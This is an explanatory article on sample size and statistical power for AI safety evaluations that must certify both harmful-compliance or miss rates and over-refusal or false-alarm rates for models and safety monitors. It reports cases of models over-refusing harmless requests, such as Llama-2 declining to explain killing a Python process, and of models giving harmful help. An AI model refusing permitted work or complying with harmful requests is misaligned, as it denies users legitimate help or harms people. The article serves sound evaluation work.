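# Sample size and statistical power for AI safety evaluations that must control two kinds of error

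## Two kinds of error and why they must be measured together

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves acceptably when people ask it for dangerous things. The system is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers build safeguards into the model by training it to decline dangerous requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. They also add safeguards around the model, most commonly a monitor that flags requests, answers or actions as harmful. The monitor can be a classifier, a probe on the model's internal activity, or a second model.

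A safeguard can fail by letting harm through or by stopping something harmless. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example of the second failure. The model Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process" (a routine way to stop a computer program), replying that it could not help anyone harm a living being.

To vouch for a safeguard, an evaluator has to show that both kinds of error are rare enough. The evaluator can only estimate the true error rates from how often the system fails on the test items, and so must work out how many harmful and how many harmless items the test needs.

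### One table, four rates

All the error rates come from a single two-by-two table. The columns give what each item really was, the rows give what the system did with it, and "harmful" is the positive class, meaning the class that the safeguard is there to detect. Here is the table for an invented test of a monitor:

| | 200 harmful items | 1,000 harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the item | 190 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) |
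| Monitor lets the item pass | 10 (false negatives) | 995 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 190 out of 200, or 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%. The medical terms are sensitivity for recall and specificity for one minus the false-alarm rate. Some authors prefer the miss rate, which is one minus recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on language models, pairs the miss rate with the false-alarm rate and counts a monitor as effective only if both are low.

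Two more rates describe a model that answers requests itself. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. It corresponds to the miss rate, although what counts as a miss is more complicated here. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. It corresponds to the false alarm rate, with refusals in place of flags.

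Each of these rates uses only one column of the table, so an evaluator can double the number of harmless items without changing the expected recall. Single-number summaries lack this property. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) scores refusal with F1, which averages recall with precision (the share of flagged or refused items that are harmful). F1 covers safety and usability in one figure, but if the evaluator adds more harmless prompts of the same kind, a model that refuses some of them will produce more false positives, and its F1 will fall although the model has not changed.

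### Why harmful compliance is not one minus refusal

An answer to a harmful request may itself be safe, so counting every non-refusal as harmful compliance can overstate the harmful compliance rate. Al Hasan and Biswas use automated judges to sort every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and they count only unsafe compliance towards the rate. If a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests, answers 25 safely and gives real help with 5, its harmful compliance rate is 5%, whereas counting every non-refusal would give 30%.

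Developers now train for that middle category on purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI shifted the focus of its safety training from whether the model complies or refuses to whether its output is safe. In the paper's example, a user asks how to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, whose safety training centred on refusals, gave full technical details when the question was worded neutrally but refused outright when the same request was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5, after the new training, withheld the currents and circuit values but pointed the user to the fireworks safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for vendors. An evaluator who counts only refusals has no suitable category for that answer.

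A response can also open with a refusal and still do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts where the response did not facilitate the harm. In one scenario about illegal drugs, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details of how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses of this type, including ones that discouraged drug use, whereas someone counting refusals might well have passed them.

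Partial answers also make the error rate on harmless prompts ambiguous. *OPIUM* (2026), a paper on adjusting how readily a model refuses, grades replies to harmless prompts as direct refusal, safe partial compliance or full compliance. With the paper's method applied, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 61.32% of the harmless prompts fully and 94.34% at least partly. Its over-refusal rate is therefore about 6% if only direct refusals count, and about 39% if partial compliance counts as well.

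Yuan and colleagues sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. A dual-use prompt looks legitimate, but a detailed enough answer could do harm. The two-by-two table has no column for dual-use prompts, so the evaluator has to assign them to a column by a written rule or leave them out. The evaluator should decide this before seeing any results, because the choice can change both error rates.

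### A model has one operating point, a monitor has a curve

An operating point is a system's pair of error rates at one fixed setting. A model that answers requests has one such point, consisting of its harmful compliance rate, measured on harmful prompts, and its over-refusal rate, measured on harmless prompts.

"Fixed setting" matters here. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 through its programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages), and again with the near-final system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai. The first setup gave a harmless response rate of 94.67%, which means about 5.3% harmful compliance, with 0% over-refusal. The second gave about 0.5% harmful compliance and 0.34% over-refusal. The underlying model is identical, yet a limit of 1% on harmful compliance would divide the two setups. (Both runs left out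 the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so neither is the operating point that customers meet.)

Most monitors produce a score and flag an item when the score crosses a chosen threshold. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for instance, compares its raw score with a single threshold. A less strict threshold flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones, so recall and the false-alarm rate generally rise together, though one may stay the same. Each threshold gives one operating point, and plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

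Companies choose how to trade false alarms against missed harmful requests. Anthropic's launch announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that the company tuned conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure pools harmful and harmless sessions, so it measures neither the false-alarm rate nor recall.

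A model can also acquire something like a threshold. *OPIUM* examines steering, which adds a fixed direction, here one associated with refusing, to a model's internal activity while it runs. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, standard steering cut harmful compliance from 32.50% to 14.06% on 320 harmful prompts, but it also cut full answers to 318 harmless prompts from 56.29% to 38.36%. The paper's own method improved on the unsteered model on both counts, with 27.50% harmful compliance and 61.32% full answers, though its safety gain was much smaller than that of standard steering. Results on the harmful prompts alone would show an improvement for both methods, but not that standard steering increased errors on harmless prompts while the paper's method reduced them.

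### Why one rate alone is uninformative

A model can achieve a harmful compliance rate of zero by refusing every request, which makes it useless, or an over-refusal rate of zero by never refusing, however harmful the request.

Monitors are even easier to game, because a threshold low enough to flag everything gives 100% recall. A monitor that flags 95% of items at random has an expected recall of 95%, the same as the monitor in the table above, but its expected false-alarm rate is also 95%. Medical statisticians make the same argument about diagnostic tests. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) call a hypothesis about sensitivity alone "usually pointless" for any test with an adjustable threshold, since the investigator can move the threshold until sensitivity reaches the desired value. The same holds for specificity alone. They conclude that a study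 needs a joint hypothesis that sets minimums for both sensitivity and specificity.

There is little good evidence that a low rate of one error in real systems predicts a low rate of the other. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both rates for 21 models with openly available weights and found a correlation of −0.032 between them. On OR-Bench, which combines harmless prompts that look risky with a toxic set, Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both errors. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively orthogonal, which is a somewhat stronger claim than 21 models can support. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about −0.46 to 0.41. Even a correlation at either end of that range would be far too weak to let an evaluator infer one rate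 from the other.

This finding is consistent with the steering result. Pushing a single model towards refusal tends to move both rates, but when comparing models, differences in training matter more than how far each developer pushed.

A model's ranking can also depend on which of the two rates is reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports tests of the model as an agent on coding and computer tasks, without the production safeguards. It helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

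Some researchers already consider both kinds of error when reporting results. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a model's weights to make it refuse selected categories of request, charts refusal of harmful prompts but marks a result as infeasible for deployment if over-refusal exceeds 10%. Certification also needs a limit on harmful compliance, and both limits have to apply to the true rates, not just the rates observed in the test.

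### Observed rates and certified rates

Suppose an evaluator will accept a false-alarm rate of at most 3% and runs a monitor on 100 harmless items. The monitor flags none of them, so the observed rate is 0%. What can the evaluator claim about the true rate, assuming the items are independent and typical of what the monitor will face?

A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance (0.97^100) of producing no false alarms on 100 items. The 95% upper confidence bound is the true rate at which this result would have exactly a 5% chance, which here is 2.95%. To certify that a rate is within a limit, the evaluator must show that this bound, not just the observed rate, is within it. Zero false alarms in 100 items is therefore enough to certify a rate below 3% but not below 1%, because a monitor with a true rate of 1% would produce the same result 37% of the time. For recall, where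 higher is better, the evaluator uses a lower bound in the same way.

The significance level is the largest chance the evaluator will tolerate of passing a monitor whose true rate is at or beyond the limit. It is usually 5%, which corresponds to a bound with 95% confidence. Power is the chance that a monitor that is good enough passes. In this example even one false alarm means failure, because one in 100 has an upper bound of about 4.7%, above the 3% limit. A monitor with a true rate of 0.5%, one-sixth of the limit, has only a 61% chance of producing no false alarms. The power is therefore 61%, and the evaluator would reject this good monitor roughly four times in ten. More test items would increase the power without raising the significance level.

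Published results often give only the observed rate. Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate without a system prompt as "0%", with no margin of error. Al Hasan and Biswas give 95% intervals, but list several models' harmful compliance rates as "0.00±0.00". The textbook formula gives a margin of zero whenever the count is zero, however small the test. Judging by the margins for other models, their OR-Bench runs used about 650 toxic prompts. Zero harmful answers in 650 is a good result, but it still leaves an upper bound of roughly 0.46% on the true rate.

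Korevaar and colleagues describe a medical study in which confidence intervals changed the conclusion. Cohen and colleagues tested decision rules for diagnosing streptococcal throat infection in children, and required both sensitivity and specificity to be above 85%. One rule's observed rates met both requirements, but its confidence intervals extended below 85%, so they judged it insufficient. They added that the study may have had too few patients. Planning the sample size in advance is also rare in medicine. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, of which no more than 11% justified their sample size.

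### A monitor with two limits

Suppose a monitor must have a false-alarm rate below 1% and recall above 90%. The operating points that satisfy both limits form the target region. Its developers expect a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and recall of 95% based on earlier work, which would put the monitor comfortably inside the region. The evaluator wants to certify both rates at 95% confidence.

The invented table at the start matches the rates the developers predicted exactly, with 5 false alarms in 1,000 harmless items and 190 catches in 200 harmful ones. The monitor passes on recall, with a lower bound a little under 92%, but fails on false alarms because the upper bound is about 1.05%. It would therefore not get its certificate, even though it performed as predicted. The evaluator needs to know how many items of each kind would give such a monitor a good chance of passing both tests.

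## How the limits for the two errors are chosen

The monitor in the last example had to keep false alarms below 1% and recall above 90%. These limits affect which monitors pass and how many items the test needs. For medicine, Korevaar and colleagues propose a procedure called targeted test evaluation, which starts from what doctors will do with a test result and works back to the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would justify using the test.

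### From intended use to a target region

The investigator first describes the condition, the patients, the setting and the other tests in the existing clinical pathway, and then defines the new test's role. A triage test decides who goes on to an existing test, an add-on test follows an existing test, and a replacement test is used instead of one. A new test can also open up a treatment pathway that did not exist before. The investigator then estimates what share of the tested patients have the condition, works out what happens to patients who get a wrong result, and weighs the harms of the two errors against each other. From this, the investigator sets the minimum acceptable sensitivity and specificity before the study begins.

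A test's role can greatly change the minimum sensitivity and specificity it needs. Korevaar and colleagues say that a useful triage test might have a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30%, since it would miss one in 1,000 people with the disease and spare 30% of those without it further testing. This test would fail a rule that both rates must exceed 50%. If a positive result leads straight to treatment with serious side effects, the test needs high specificity instead.

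In their study of strep throat in children, Cohen and colleagues based the limits on expert opinion and the number of antibiotic prescriptions they would accept. They assumed that 35 of every 100 children with a sore throat had strep. Experts wanted a sensitivity of at least 80–90%, and at 85% a decision rule would lead to about 30 correct prescriptions. Cohen and colleagues would accept 40 prescriptions in total, down from a baseline of at least 60. That left 10 prescriptions for the 65 children without strep, which gives a specificity of about 85%.

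Other minimums come from surveys or expert consensus. In one survey that Korevaar and colleagues cite, 67 of 84 pediatricians were willing to miss no more than 5% of strep infections. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission* uses minimums of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a tuberculosis screening test, which come from a 2014 World Health Organization consensus meeting.

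The two minimums make the target region a rectangle in the top left corner of ROC space. According to *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a paper on the design of diagnostic studies, guidelines recommend the same structure, with sensitivity and specificity as primary endpoints that must each beat their own minimum.

With minimums in place, the investigator can calculate a sample size. Korevaar and colleagues do this for the strep study, assuming a true sensitivity of 92% and a true specificity of 95%. The study would have needed 179 infected children and 76 uninfected ones. The infected group is larger because 92% is closer than 95% to the 85% minimum. At 35% prevalence, finding 179 infected children would mean recruiting about 511 children.

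Few investigators do any of this. In the review of 126 diagnostic studies mentioned earlier, only 12% reported a statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims. Korevaar and colleagues also cite surveys that found a sample size justification in 5% of diagnostic studies in eight leading medical journals, 3% of those on depression screening, and 3% of those in ophthalmology.

### Blocking and reviewing call for different limits

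The same steps work for an AI monitor. Take an invented service that receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

Suppose first that the monitor blocks whatever it flags. A false alarm then turns away a legitimate user, and nobody corrects the mistake. Each day, a 1% limit on false alarms allows up to 990 such mistakes, and a 90% minimum for recall lets up to 100 harmful requests through. Whether 100 is tolerable depends on the harm. A developer might accept that many requests for insults, but hardly that many for help with nerve agents. For nerve agents, the developer would want much higher recall or a second safeguard behind the monitor.

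Now suppose that the monitor is used for triage, so it only sends flagged items to human reviewers, who can read 5,000 a day. Up to 1,000 of the flagged items could be harmful, which leaves room for 4,000 false alarms among 99,000 harmless requests, or about 4%. Since a false alarm now takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, the developer can demand more recall, say 98%. A monitor with 99% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate meets both of these limits, but it raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking. One with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate is good enough for blocking but misses too many harmful requests for triage.

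Reviewers make mistakes too. If they confirm only 95% of the harmful items they read, a system whose monitor has 98% recall will have an overall recall of about 93%. Review also can't stop a user from getting a harmful answer if the answer is sent before a reviewer reads it, though the user may still be banned afterward.

Korevaar and colleagues also describe a method by Pepe and colleagues, in which the evaluator decides how likely a flagged case must be to be a true one before the next step is justified. If reviewers will accept four false alarms for every harmful item flagged, that probability is 20%. If 1% of requests are harmful, recall must then be at least 24.75 times the false-alarm rate. The acceptable region in ROC space is a triangle instead of a rectangle. It includes a monitor with 5% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which misses 95% of harmful requests, so an evaluator who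 uses this method would still want a minimum for recall.

### The case for a single score

Setting separate limits for the two errors can lead a developer to reject the better system. Suppose the developer of the invented service considers one missed harmful request as bad as 99 false alarms. The monitor with 99% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate misses 10 harmful requests a day and flags 2,970 harmless ones, which together are as bad as 3,960 false alarms. The monitor with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate misses 50 and flags 495, which together are as bad as 5,445 false alarms. The blocking limits rule out the first monitor and allow the second, which is a mistake if the 99-to-1 weighting reflects the developer's priorities.

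A single score avoids the problem by letting a low rate of one error make up for a high rate of the other. Several such scores are in use. In the formulas below, r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate, p is the share of requests that are harmful, k is the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss, and c is the cost per request of running the monitor.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected cost of errors | k·p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·f |
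| Net benefit over having no monitor | k·p·r − (1 − p)·f − c |
| Youden's index, J | r − f |
| Balanced accuracy | (r + 1 − f) / 2, which equals (J + 1) / 2 |
| Product of the two correct rates | r·(1 − f) |
| Geometric mean of the two correct rates | √(r·(1 − f)) |
| Harmonic mean of the two correct rates | 2·r·(1 − f) / (r + 1 − f) |

Expected cost and net benefit make the weight given to a miss explicit, whereas Youden's index (J) hides it. In the course book *Design and Evaluation of Diagnostic Studies*, Vach, Reiser and colleagues (2017) show that net benefit becomes Youden's index if a miss has a weight of 1/p, a false alarm has a weight of 1/(1 − p) and everything else has a weight of zero. J therefore treats one miss as equal to 99 false alarms when 1% of requests are harmful (the source of the invented developer's figure), and to 999 when 0.1% are. Anyone who uses J to choose a safeguard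 is accepting a ratio that depends on how rare harm is.

The best recent argument for a single score is about choosing judges (the models or people who label other models' responses). Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that two numbers leave the choice ambiguous when one judge has higher sensitivity and another has higher specificity. They derive J from the judge's task. If a behaviour has a true frequency x, a judge with sensitivity r and false-positive rate f will report a frequency of r·x + f·(1 − x). A true difference between two models is therefore multiplied by r − f, which is J, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference.

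In 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models, selecting the judge by balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This is good evidence for using J to choose a judge for measurement, where all that matters is how well it separates models. But a safeguard's errors affect real people. Collot and colleagues warn that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have a higher false-positive rate, and that safety teams may care most about recall.

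One of their real cases shows how much the choice of criterion matters. On 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations, judge A had 76% recall and 85% specificity, while judge B had 57% and 92%. A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. It catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. A would still have had the higher J with up to 11 for each. But an evaluator with a 10% limit on false alarms would have to rule A out, because its false alarm rate is 15%.

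Safety researchers have started to use such scores for models too. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts and computed J as the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. This is a fair argument against judging models by overall refusal rate, but reporting the two rates side by side would have shown the same thing. It would also distinguish between models that have the same J. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and 40% of benign ones has a J of 0.6, and so does a model that refuses 60% of dual-use prompts and no benign ones, yet a biologist would find them very different to work with. The dual-use prompts also keep a legitimate research context, so it is debatable whether refusing them should count as success.

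Some authors try to limit compensation between the two errors by changing the type of average. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of safety and compliance, on the grounds that an arithmetic mean lets a high value mask a low one. This works at the extremes. A model that refuses everything has an arithmetic mean of 50%, but its harmonic and geometric means are both zero. When both error rates are low, the type of average makes almost no difference. The monitor with 99% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate has a balanced accuracy of 98.0% and a harmonic mean of 97.99%. Certification mostly concerns systems with low error rates, so changing the average is not a substitute for setting a limit on each error.

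### A rectangle and a line

The disagreement is easiest to see in ROC space, where the blocking limits form a rectangle one percentage point wide and ten high. Operating points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − p)/(k·p), which is 1 for the invented service. Suppose the developer will tolerate an expected cost of at most the equivalent of 6,930 false alarms a day. A monitor then passes if it lies on or above the line that starts at 93% recall on the left edge and rises by one percentage point of recall for each percentage point of false-alarm rate.

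| Recall | False-alarm rate | Daily cost, in false alarms | Rectangle | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 5,445 | passes | passes |
| 99% | 3% | 3,960 | fails | passes |
| 91% | 0.5% | 9,405 | passes | fails |

Because this line cuts through the rectangle, some monitors meet both limits but exceed the budget, while others are within budget but break a limit. With a looser budget of 10,890, the line would pass through the rectangle's bottom right corner, at 90% recall and 1% false alarms. Every monitor inside the rectangle would then be within budget, and the only disagreements would be over monitors that are within budget but break a limit.

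### When a weighted sum needs fewer items

Let the score be a weighted sum of the two error rates, a·(1 − r) + b·f. With n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless items, the variance of its estimate is

a²·r(1 − r)/n₁ + b²·f(1 − f)/n₀

There is no covariance term because, as Vach and colleagues note, the two rates come from separate groups.

In the invented test from earlier, with 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the monitor failed the rectangle's limit on false alarms. With both weights equal to 1, the estimated sum of the error rates is 5.5%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% upper bound is about 8.1%. The looser cost line allows a sum of 11%, so the monitor passes easily on the same data. It would have roughly a 96% chance of passing even with 200 harmful and 200 harmless items. That is too few for the rectangle, because showing a false-alarm rate below 1% takes at least 299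 harmless items, even if the monitor flags none of them.

The saving comes from adding the two margins together. This monitor beats the recall limit by 5 percentage points and the false-alarm limit by only 0.5, so its combined margin is 5.5 points. But adding the margins would also let a monitor with 99% recall have a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, which is ten times the limit. At that rate, it would block 9,900 harmless requests a day. A low false-alarm rate can make up for very little missing recall, since a monitor with no false alarms could only go down to 89% recall, one point below the limit.

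Tightening the line to prevent this removes the saving in sample size. The stricter line allows a sum of 7%, which leaves a margin of 1.5 points. With 1,000 harmless items, the test would need about 2,200 harmful ones for a 90% chance of passing. Vach and colleagues expect a weighted average to reduce sample sizes substantially, and cite a 2012 paper by Vach and others that explored the idea for studies of a single test. That seems right when a system is far better than required on one rate and the evaluator is willing to let this offset the other, but using a single score does not always reduce the sample size.

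A narrower margin of error can also come partly from the way a score is scaled. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging language models, averages the refusal rate on 749 harmful prompts with the non-refusal rate on 940 benign ones. For a model that refuses 58.61% of the harmful prompts, the 95% margin is ±3.5 points on that rate and at most ±2.4 on the average. But averaging also halves the effect of each rate, so a ten-point change in harmful refusals moves the score by only five points. Small tests are imprecise whether or not the rates are averaged. *RefusalBench* has 47 prompts per risk tier and calls a J above 0.6 high discrimination, but a J of 0.6 from refusal rates of 80% and 20% has a margin of about ±0.16 if each prompt counts once.

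Eckert and Vach (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, observe that different stakeholders may weight the two rates differently, and that checking a weighted average afterwards against a joint confidence region is very conservative. So an evaluator who wants the saving in items has to fix the weights in advance and know p. If only 0.5% of the invented service's requests are harmful and a miss still counts as much as 99 false alarms, the monitor with 95% recall becomes the better one. Its errors are equivalent to about 2,970 false alarms, against 3,480 for the monitor with 99% recall.

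Separate limits on the two error rates seem better for certification. Misses and false alarms usually hurt different people, and a user whom the monitor wrongly blocks gains little from its high recall. People can also check these limits without agreeing on k or p, although they need some view of both to choose the limits sensibly. Korevaar and colleagues add that thresholds chosen by Youden's index often leave both sensitivity and specificity too low for clinical decisions. Weidener and colleagues use J, but they also set something like a limit by saying that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of 15 plainly harmful prompts.

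Several monitors or thresholds may meet the limits, and cost can still help the developer choose among them. Vach and colleagues suggest a simple version of this for screening tests, requiring a high minimum sensitivity and then maximising specificity. A developer with credible estimates of k and p could instead choose the operating point with the lowest cost among those that meet both limits. If a point that narrowly misses the limits has a much lower cost, as with the monitor that has 99% recall, the developer has a reason to reconsider the limits before the next test, but not to waive them after this one.

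## Sample size for certifying two error rates at a fixed setting

The test in the running example had 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. A monitor with the rates its developers predicted, 95% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, would pass it only about 35% of the time. The evaluator can calculate this before collecting any data and use the same arithmetic to find a better design. The arithmetic assumes that the developers fixed the monitor's threshold beforehand and that the items are independent.

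### Two tests at the full significance level

The evaluator tries to reject the hypothesis that the monitor is not good enough:

H₀: recall ≤ 90% or false-alarm rate ≥ 1%

H₀ is true if either rate exceeds its limit, so rejecting it means showing that both rates are within their limits. The intersection-union test does this by testing each rate separately at the full 5% level and passing the monitor only if it passes both tests.

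Both tests can use the full 5% significance level, although statisticians usually divide it when they run two tests. Suppose the monitor ought to fail because its recall is only 90%. To pass overall, it must pass the recall test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the false-alarm test as well can't raise that chance. The same reasoning applies if the false-alarm rate is the bad one, so no monitor that ought to fail can pass more than 5% of the time. This holds whether or not the two tests are independent.

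An evaluator must divide the significance level when one success out of several is enough, as when testing ten candidate monitors on the same items and certifying any that pass. Westphal and Zapf (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons*, simulated ten medical tests in the worst case. With no adjustment, at least one bad test passed in 20% or more of the simulated studies, against a target of 2.5%. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of candidates, without dividing again by two for the two error rates.

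A joint confidence region supports a stronger claim, that the true recall is above one bound and the true false-alarm rate is below another. If each bound is right 95% of the time and the two samples are independent, both are right only 90.25% of the time (0.95²). For 95% joint coverage, each bound needs about 97.5% confidence. In the running example, an evaluator who passes a monitor only when this wider region fits inside the target region would need about 24% more items.

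Westphal and Zapf illustrate the difference with four invented tests on 30 patients and 90 healthy people. One test passes when they adjust the bounds only for the number of tests (a "comparison region"). None pass when they use the confidence region, which also adjusts for having two rates per test. According to Korevaar and colleagues, Cohen's team checked in the strep throat study whether a rectangular 95% confidence region lay inside the target zone. If that 95% applied to both rates jointly, the decision rules were held to a stricter standard than necessary.

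### The exact bound

Each of the two tests comes down to counting errors. Let L be the limit on an error rate, n the number of items and x the number of errors. For recall, the errors are misses and the limit is 10%. The exact upper bound on the true rate, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value U that solves

P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ x) = 5%

*RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on improving the rubrics of automated graders, gives the same bound as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which software can compute directly. It also uses a joint rule much like the intersection-union test, accepting a change to a rubric only if the lower bound on repaired errors and the upper bound on every type of new error all meet their limits.

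The evaluator doesn't need to compute U to plan a test. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, use the fact that U is within the limit exactly when P(Binomial(n, L) ≤ x) is at most 5%. For any n there is therefore a largest allowed number of errors, c, and the power is the chance that a system with true error rate e makes no more than c errors:

power = P(Binomial(n, e) ≤ c)

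To pass, the monitor may miss at most 12 of the 200 harmful items and raise at most 4 false alarms on the 1,000 harmless items. A monitor with the predicted rates meets the first condition 80% of the time and the second only 44% of the time, so it meets both about 35% of the time.

### Zero-failure plans

The smallest possible test allows no errors at all. A system exactly at the limit gets through n items without an error with probability (1 − L)^n. Setting this equal to δ, the significance level, and solving for n gives

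n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − L)

At 95% confidence, rounding up, this gives 59 items for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Zero errors in n items gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this rule to show that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take roughly three billion runs of a program without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces the rule back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

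Each error rate needs its own denominator, even when both error counts are zero. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested a checker for AI agents on 209 defective and 62 acceptable variants of agent loops, and the checker made no errors. The upper bounds on its error rates are 1.8% for accepting a defective variant and 5.8% for rejecting an acceptable one. An earlier version of the paper reported the first bound as 1.4% because it divided by all 271 variants, and an outside reviewer caught the mistake.

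Zero-failure plans need relatively few test items, but they reject most systems that are only moderately better than the limit. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 299 harmless items (0.995^299).

A clean result on 299 items is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by how much more likely it is from a safe model than from an unsafe one. A model with a 0.5% harm rate is only about 4.5 times as likely as one with a 1% harm rate to produce 299 clean answers. Kaur calculates that a tenfold difference requires 458 prompts. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that but far too small for rarer harms. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts would have a 59% chance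 of a clean result on all 520.

### Allowing some errors

An evaluator can raise the power by using more items and allowing a few errors. The table gives the smallest exact plans for certifying a false-alarm rate below 1% and shows how often monitors with two different true rates would pass.

| False alarms allowed | Harmless items | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
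| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | over 99% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99% |
| 15 | 2,306 | 88% | over 99% |
| 21 | 3,020 | 94% | over 99% |

In every row, a monitor whose true rate is 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The rows differ in how often a good monitor passes. A monitor with a tenth of the allowed rate is likely to pass with 473 items, while one with half the allowed rate needs thousands.

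Priye and colleagues found the same pattern for gates that decide whether an AI system may act on its own output. With a 10% limit and a true error rate of 5%, the same figures as for recall in the running example, reaching 80% power takes 179 items. Certifying 50 groups at once, with the significance level split between them, takes 450 items per group. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of those groups needs 13,407 items. The distance between the true rate and the limit therefore affects the required sample size far more than the number of groups does.

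### Solving the running example

The normal approximation gives a quick answer. For a limit L and a predicted error rate e,

n = [z₁₋α·√(L(1 − L)) + z₁₋β·√(e(1 − e))]² / (L − e)²

where α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and each z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for 95%).

The harmful and harmless items are separate samples, so the joint power is the product of the two tests' powers. Two tests with 90% power each have a joint power of 81%. For 90% joint power, each test needs power of √0.9, or about 95%. The formula then gives 291 harmful and 3,129 harmless items. The harmless sample must be more than ten times as large because the gap between 0.5% and 1% is small in absolute terms.

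An exact calculation shows that this plan falls slightly short. With 291 harmful items, the monitor may miss up to 20, which gives 93.9% power. With 3,129 harmless items, it may raise up to 21 false alarms, which gives 92.6% power. The joint power is 87%.

A better plan uses 298 harmful and 3,020 harmless items, and allows up to 21 errors in each group. The power is 95.4% for the harmful items and 94.4% for the harmless items, so the joint power is 90.1%. This plan uses seven more harmful items than the first one, but 109 fewer harmless items.

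Fewer harmless items can give more power because the allowed number of errors has to be a whole number. From 3,020 to 3,136 harmless items, the allowance stays at 21 false alarms, so each extra item only adds another chance of an error, and power falls from 94.4% to 92.4%. At 3,137 items, the allowance rises to 22 and power jumps to 95.1%. Exact power plotted against the number of items therefore has a sawtooth shape.

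A plan at the top of a tooth is efficient but fragile. If the evaluator has to discard even one of the 3,020 harmless items, perhaps because its label was wrong, the allowance drops to 20 and the power to about 91%. An evaluator who expects to lose some items should collect spares and decide in advance which ones to use. Another option is to use a larger sample, because from 3,487 harmless items upward, the power for the harmless items never drops below 95%.

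These numbers depend heavily on the developers' prediction. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.2% instead of 0.5%, a plan with 913 harmless items and up to 4 false alarms has about 96% power. If the true rate is 0.8%, the normal formula gives a sample size of about 23,900 harmless items.

### When harmful items cost more

A harmful test item may need an expert to write it and another to check it, while harmless ones are often plentiful. The two sides don't need equal power, so an evaluator can use fewer harmful items and make up for it with more harmless ones. These four plans all have a joint power of just over 90%:

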